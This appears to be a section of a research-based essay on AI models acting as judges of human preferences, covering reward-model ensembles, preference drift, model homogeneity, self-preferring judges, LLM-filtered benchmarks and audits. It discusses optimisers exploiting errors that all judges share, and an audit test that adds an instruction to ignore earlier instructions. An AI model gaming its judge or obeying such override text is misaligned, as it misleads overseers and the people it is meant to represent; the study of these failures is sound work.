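### Judges that disagree or are unsure

A second response is to lower the score of any option about which the judge is uncertain. A developer can train several reward models that differ slightly and combine their scores for an option, for example as

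$$\text{score} = \bar{s} - k \cdot \text{variance},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score, the variance measures how far the models disagree, and $k$ sets how much disagreement should count. A cautious alternative is to take the lowest score any of them gives. If a phrase fools one model out of five, the other four will expose it.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues ran an experiment like Gao, Schulman and Hilton's, but with five reward models. Both cautious rules nearly eliminated the fall in the gold score under best-of-$n$ sampling. In reinforcement learning, the rules worked best when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped, especially when their members had been pretrained separately, but that all the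 members sometimes made the same mistake, which the trained model exploited.

Both results make sense if part of each judge's error is common to all of them. Suppose each of $m$ judges has an error variance of 1, and a share $c$ of it is common. The average of their scores then has an error variance of

$$c + \frac{1-c}{m}.$$

With five judges and no common error, the talk rated best out of 100 would have a true value of 2.29, up from 1.77 with one judge. If half of the error is common, five judges would raise the value only to 1.98, and an unlimited number only to 2.05. Language models seem to share a good deal of their error. In Machidon and colleagues' study, pairs of strong models agreed on the reasons for a moral verdict far more often than pairs of people did.

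Uncertainty estimates have the same limitation. They help when the judge is uncertain about an option, but a judge that always rewards a certain phrase will show no uncertainty about it. Penalising uncertainty will also steer an optimiser towards mistakes that the judge makes with high confidence.

The remaining check is to have people rate the options the search chose, which can reveal mistakes that all the model judges share. If a phrase had caused every judge to overrate the winning proposals, most library members who read them would not be swayed by it.

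The remedy works only as long as people can judge the options themselves. One commenter took this to be the real disagreement between MIRI and its critics. Developers already get models to do small tasks sensibly through ordinary training, but MIRI expects that to fail once systems make plans that people can't supervise. Others in the thread replied that developers can test their methods on weaker models first and watch how well they work as the models improve. Such tests are informative while people can still recognise a bad plan. If people approve plans whose faults they can't see, their ratings will contain the same kind of error as the judge's, and retraining the judge on those ratings will make it more confident in its mistakes.

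## How encoded preferences drift from the people they represent

A model judge can stop representing people even if nobody optimises against it. Its encoded preferences are the ranking of options that its judgements imply, whether or not anyone holds that ranking. Drift is a growing gap between these preferences and those of the people the model was meant to represent. The gap can grow because training changes the model, because people change, or because someone uses models to select which text and data to keep.

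### Old text and frequent writers

A model learns from text written up to a certain date, but people keep changing their minds after that. In Gallup's polls, American support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021. If a model's training text spans that whole period, it includes arguments from both the earlier majority against and the later majority in favor, and readers can seldom tell from an argument how many people still accept it.

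The text also over-represents people who write a lot. In a forum with 1,000 members, for example, 50 might write 80% of the posts. If 80% of those 50 want to ban cars from the town centre and 30% of the other members do, about 70% of the posts will favour the ban, but only about a third of the members will. Training a model on newer posts would update it on the frequent writers' views but would not make it represent the other members any better.

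*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) tested language models on text written after their training data ended. The models predicted this text less well, and making them larger did not solve the problem. The study measured word prediction, so it is only indirect evidence about values. Human reference data also becomes outdated. For example, the comparison of models' moral foundations with people's used ratings from 2015.

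### Opinions that come with the training data

Post-training can change a model's opinions even when developers only want to teach it to follow instructions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models saved at different points in post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o labelled each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%.

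The largest changes came early, while the models were learning from example answers. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and an older OpenAI chatbot, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. Nearly all of that rise came in the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-generated instructions and answers, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the examples related to the 11 topics, of which 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

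Preference training, in which a model learns from choices between two answers, usually had a smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues call it minimal, which fits their figures for abortion better than those for climate change. On climate change, two of the three training methods raised support by 0.20 and 0.27. They attribute the generally small effect to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in style. When they built pairs with opposite stances and marked the supportive answer as preferred, direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised support for immigration by 0.53. Another method, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, left support for immigration unchanged.

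Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the mix of opinions directly. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They then trained models on 11 sets of answers, in which the first group's share ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. If a model's answers match the first group's majority on $n_1$ questions and the second group's on $n_2$, its agreement score is

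$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

A score of 0.5 means the model favors each group equally often. If 70% of the training answers come from the first group and the trained model scores 0.9, training has amplified the imbalance by 0.2.

All five training sequences that the researchers tried amplified the imbalance on questions the training had covered. Always giving the likeliest answer could explain part of this, because a model that has learned that 70% of the answers to a question go one way would then go that way every time. It can't explain all of it, because the pattern persisted when the researchers used the models' full probabilities. Amplification was weaker when the models reasoned in writing first. On questions the training had not covered, the models still leaned towards the larger group, though less strongly.

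The experiment treats each group's majority answer as the group's opinion, so a group that splits 51 to 49 counts as unanimous. It therefore shows how one group's opinion can crowd out another's, but does not measure what happens to minority opinions within each group.

### Models that resemble one another

Suppose a library replaces a panel of 20 members with five language models. The members would have voted 11 to 9 for a talk on beekeeping, and the models all vote for it. The decision is the same, but the librarian no longer learns that nine members would rather hear something else.

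How often this happens depends on how similar the models are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They measured the similarity of the answers with an embedding model, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Alibaba models produced the same one.

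These numbers are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains after this correction.

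They also disputed the best-known example in the original paper, in which metaphors about time formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 new answers from 15 more recent models, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver, with some answers using several images. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. The two-cluster description was wrong, but those answers were hardly more varied than it implied, since nine in ten used the same image. Time was also one of the topics with the least varied answers among the 12 that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

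Neither team asked people to write metaphors about time, and many people might also have chosen a river. The studies therefore show that models repeat themselves and one another, but not how much more they do so than people.

Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of the models' answers. Model judges and reward models agreed less with the average human rating when the raters disagreed with one another or when the answers were similar in quality. Some of this drop is expected, because any judge's correlation with people falls when the items are close in quality. Machidon and colleagues' finding that strong models agree closely with one another about moral reasons is better evidence about replacing a panel, because they compared judgements directly.

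### Judges that prefer machine-written text

Similar models may also favour one another's writing. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films, with one option described by a person and the other by a model. The models consistently tended to pick the model-described option. The machine-written descriptions may have been better, so the researchers also gave such choices to a small group of human research assistants, who overall favoured those descriptions less than the models did. With so few people, the size of the difference is uncertain, but a shop or journal that screens submissions with a model could put people who write their own descriptions at a disadvantage.

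A narrower form of favouritism arises when the same model supplies the training data and the verdict. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Dawei Li and colleagues studied it as follows:

1. A large model writes example answers.
2. A smaller student model trains on them and picks up some of the large model's habits.
3. The large model, or a close relative of it, judges the student against a student that learned from a different model.

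The judges favoured their own students but were poor at recognising their answers, so asking a judge to identify the author would not reveal the bias. The bias tended to be larger on subjective questions, which include most questions about interest and taste. If a model is trained on a judge's labels and then evaluated by the same judge, part of the measured improvement will be a closer match to that judge's habits.

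Preferences can pass from a teacher model to a student model even through data that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues trained teacher models to lean towards one demographic group or another, then had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three collections: puzzles about what a word refers to, general exam questions, and school mathematics problems. Student models trained only on these answers leaned towards the same group as their teachers when given the opinion survey. The effect appeared in the average results for every collection, student model and pair of groups. Because the researchers deliberately made the teachers lean, an ordinary model may pass on less. But training on another model's mathematics answers could still pass on that model's opinions.

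### How models made a grammar test easier for models

Operators often use a model to filter bad items out of a collection before anyone uses it. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) examined what such a filter removes, using grammar tests for which many people's individual judgements are public.

Each item in these tests is a pair of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, with one labelled acceptable. A language model passes an item if it gives the sentence labelled acceptable the higher probability. Some labels don't match what native speakers think, so test developers normally pay people to check them. Tang and Qu used 348 English pairs with about 20 raters each and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 raters each. A good checker should find the 19 English pairs and 112 French pairs for which at most half of the raters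 chose the sentence labelled acceptable.

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then checked every pair. They either chose the more natural sentence or rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5. The rating version flagged a pair unless the sentence labelled acceptable got the higher rating. The table compares some of these checks with panels of one, three and five people, using the remaining people's judgements as the standard.

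| Checker | English: agrees with people | English: bad labels found | French: agrees with people | French: bad labels found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 86.2% | 50% |
| Majority of three people | 91.9% | 46% | 91.3% | 50% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% | 92.9% | 49% |
| Gemini, choosing | 95.3% | 9% | 91.4% | 41% |
| Claude, choosing | 94.0% | 20% | 90.3% | 46% |
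| Majority of three models, choosing | 94.9% | 11% | 91.7% | 39% |
| Gemini, rating | 90.1% | 39% | 77.9% | 75% |

In English, the models that chose between sentences agreed with people more often than a panel of five did, but missed most of the bad labels. Because about 95% of the labels are good, a checker that accepted every label would also agree with people about 95% of the time, without finding any bad ones. Models that rated the sentences separately found more bad labels but also flagged many good ones.

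Tang and Qu then gave the tests to ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Among the pairs whose labels most people accepted, the models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those that Gemini's ratings had flagged than on the rest. With each of the seven model-based checks, all ten models scored lower on the flagged pairs.

In one French pair about a painter's materials, eleven of the twelve raters preferred the sentence with *matériaux* to the one with *médiums*. Only two of the ten models did, and all seven checks flagged the pair. Deleting flagged pairs would remove this one, although its label is good and most models get it wrong.

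If a filter removes a share $f$ of the items, and models score $g$ points lower on those than on the rest, their measured accuracy rises by $f \times g$ points. Removing 20% of the items when the gap is 25 points adds 5 points, although no model has improved. In the study, filtering with Gemini's ratings raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random. In French, the filter removed 426 pairs, only 85 of which had bad labels, and left 27 bad labels in the test.

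Tang and Qu also had people flag pairs, to test whether anyone's doubts would pick out the difficult ones. Models scored 13.7 points lower on good pairs that one person had flagged, and 21.7 points lower on those that a majority of three had flagged. Every model check produced a larger gap than one person did. The checks based on choosing also produced larger gaps than the panel of three, at 27.5 to 32.2 points, but those based on rating did not. Models' doubts therefore coincide with other models' mistakes more closely than one person's doubts do.

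The researchers planned every step in advance, then repeated the study in Dutch. The gap was 13.4 points, and filtering raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than random removal. But filtering by people also raises models' scores, because models do badly on pairs with bad labels. In English and Dutch, the models scored the same on average whether Gemini or people had done the filtering. In French, they scored 3.4 points higher after Gemini's filtering. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed in the English and French tests.

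The study gives strong evidence that a model filter removes valid items on which models fail, and weaker evidence that the resulting test overstates models' ability more than a test filtered by people does. Tang and Qu suggest that the checkers and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, but they did not test this. If the same thing happens when models screen talks or research ideas, they will remove the ones that people would like but models rate poorly, and those people will never see them.

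### People who adjust to the models

A judge can also cause drift by influencing people. If it rewards a certain kind of writing, people who want to pass will produce more of it, readers will get used to it, and later models will train on the result.

A toy calculation shows why this drift is hard to detect. Suppose people rate a style of story 50 out of 100 on average. Each new model learns from what people currently write but overestimates their rating by 10 points, and people then move a fifth of the way towards the model's estimate before the next model is trained. Their average rating rises by 2 points per generation. After ten generations it is 70, and a new model's estimate is 80. Comparing each new model with people's current ratings would show a steady gap of 10 points, even though people's ratings have risen by 20. If the developers never retrained the first model, its estimate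 would stay at 60 and the gap would shrink towards zero. The model would seem to become more accurate, but only because people's ratings had moved towards its estimate.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues proposed that such a loop entrenches existing beliefs, including false ones, and makes them less diverse. They supported this with a formal model and with simulations in which language models played the people who consult an AI system. The simulations show that the loop can narrow a population's beliefs under their assumptions, but not how strongly real people respond. Simulated people who are already too alike may also converge too easily.

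The researchers also studied real conversations from WildChat and found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions. This fits their hypothesis, but the drops could also have occurred because the new versions attracted different users or suited different tasks. The conversations couldn't show the whole loop, because that would require tracing users' changed views into later training text and then into a later model.

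*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) gives better evidence for one part of the loop. In this experiment, some writers of very short stories could get ideas from GPT-4. Compared with stories written without help, readers rated theirs as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, and the loss of variety appeared only across the whole collection. The experiment did not test whether the writers' own tastes had changed.

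### When the people might be wrong

Some gaps between a model and people don't count against the model. In the photograph study, the five workers who disagreed with GPT-4o and chose a bird over a sculpture may have mistaken the sculpture for an insect. If they learned what it was, they might change their minds, and GPT-4o's answer would then have been closer to their informed view than their own first answer was. Ghafouri and colleagues give another reason for caution about human answers, which is that people sometimes rate things they have no settled view about. A model that has learned from long reviews and careful arguments might reflect people's considered views better than a click for which a worker was paid one cent.

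But the same defence would excuse any error. A model will also disagree with people if it prefers machine-written abstracts or learned its views on immigration from an old chatbot's answers, and neither cause involves careful thought. A well-argued explanation doesn't show that the model's choice came from careful thought, because a model can produce one for either choice.

When a model disagrees with people, whether it is wrong depends largely on whether their reactions are the target or only a proxy for something else. If researchers want to know which drug will work, a trial can show that the experts were wrong and the model was right. For grammar, native speakers' usage is itself the standard. Tang and Qu cite work by Jennifer Hu and colleagues, who found that models match linguists' intended labels more often than people do and argued that people's supposed errors often reflect real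 variation. Such a model is useful for enforcing a rule, but it is a misleading record of how people talk. Interest is like grammar in this respect, because someone who knows about a sculpture, has looked at it properly and still finds a bird more interesting isn't mistaken.

Researchers could test disputed cases by giving people the missing facts and more time, without revealing the model's answer, and asking again some weeks later in different words. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what the person does and fits their related views. If people move towards the model's answer and their new view shows these signs, the model correctly predicted their considered judgement. If they keep their original view and it shows these signs, the model is wrong about them. Some answers will show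 none of the signs, in which case the person has no preference for the model to match.

### Retraining on fresh human ratings

Zhang and colleagues expected their judge of interestingness to fail once a system optimised against it, so they proposed having people rate its output and training it further on those ratings. They suggested that this could also teach the judge about skills it had misunderstood, or fit it to a particular field. The same procedure could correct drift from other causes, since people would base new ratings on their current views. Zhang and colleagues left the procedure to future work, so their experiments don't show how well it works.

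Later results suggest that the training method matters as much as the ratings. Liu and colleagues took 11 copies of a Llama model, with leanings from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, and tried to rebalance them. Further training on example answers rebalanced every copy when between 40% and 60% of the new answers came from one party. With direct preference optimization (DPO), a balanced set of answers left the copies close to where they had started, and the most extreme copies needed a clear majority of answers from the opposing party. In some sequences of training methods that included reinforcement learning, no mix of answers rebalanced the most one-sided copies.

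A library that collects a balanced set of new ratings could therefore retrain its judge and find that little has changed. The choice of items also matters, because Bhatia and colleagues' results imply that comparing two answers with the same stance will mostly teach a model about style. To correct a judge that undervalues local history, the library should ask members to compare talks on local history with talks on other subjects, rather than two versions of the same talk.

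New ratings also come from people who may already have adjusted to the system. Developers should include some raters who haven't used it and keep the old ratings, which are the only record of what people thought before.

### Repeated audits

In an audit, the model and a new random sample of people answer the same items at regular intervals. Dated answers from both show whether the model or the people have changed, which a single agreement score can't show. The audit items must stay out of the training data, or the model will improve on them without improving elsewhere.

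Tang and Qu's results show why an audit should also report how many of the items rejected by people the model identifies. Measuring this requires a fairly large sample. If people reject 5.5% of items, as in the English test, an audit needs about 900 items to include 50 rejected ones. Statistical correction with a few human ratings can reduce the number of ratings needed to estimate an average, but it doesn't add rejected items to a sample that has too few.

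A good audit result may also be fragile. Liu and colleagues compared models that were neutral between the two parties after two stages of training. They added an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and pick the opposing party's answer. In models that had also been neutral after the first stage, 58% of the answers targeted by the instruction switched, compared with 7% in models that had first leaned Republican and 5% in those that had first leaned Democratic. An audit of the answers the models gave after training, without the added instruction, would have given them all the same score. Auditors should therefore also test how easily the answers change, and developers should tell auditors how the model was trained.

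### Pools of different models

Using several models can cancel out their individual quirks. In the study of mathematics problems, some mixtures of models matched the spread of people's ratings better than any single model did. But Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little variety if they had similar training.

How the verdicts are combined also matters. In Tang and Qu's English test, a majority vote of three models found 11% of the bad labels, while Claude alone found 20%. A majority vote discards any flag that comes from only one model, and those flags are the reason to use a varied pool. Sending an item to people whenever at least one model flags it would keep them but produce more false alarms.

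Schaeffer and colleagues showed that changing the prompt can reliably raise the measured diversity of models' answers, so some variety is available without retraining. But variety among answers need not match variety among people. A pool of models can produce ten different metaphors for time without being able to predict which ones a library's members would like. No method of counting the models' votes can recover an opinion that none of them expresses.

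### Letting people contest the result

The people a model is meant to represent may notice mistakes that its developers didn't think to test for. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues gave about 1,000 Americans a say in the principles used to train a model. That model showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed equally well on language and mathematics tests. But the participants helped set the rules in advance, which is different from being able to challenge a particular judgement later.

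People can challenge a judgement only if they know about it. A library could publish the model's scores next to its programme, but members would still not see the talks that the model had screened out. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged items to human judges instead of deleting them. In the French test, people would have checked 426 pairs instead of 1,693 and kept the good pairs among them. They would not have caught the 27 bad labels that the filter accepted, so people should also check a random sample of accepted items.

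Appeals are an uneven sample of members' views, because members with free time and strong opinions will send most of them. If the library granted every appeal, it would replace the model's bias with that of the members who complain most. It could instead respond to an appeal by asking a random group of members about the disputed talk and adding their answers to the next round of training.
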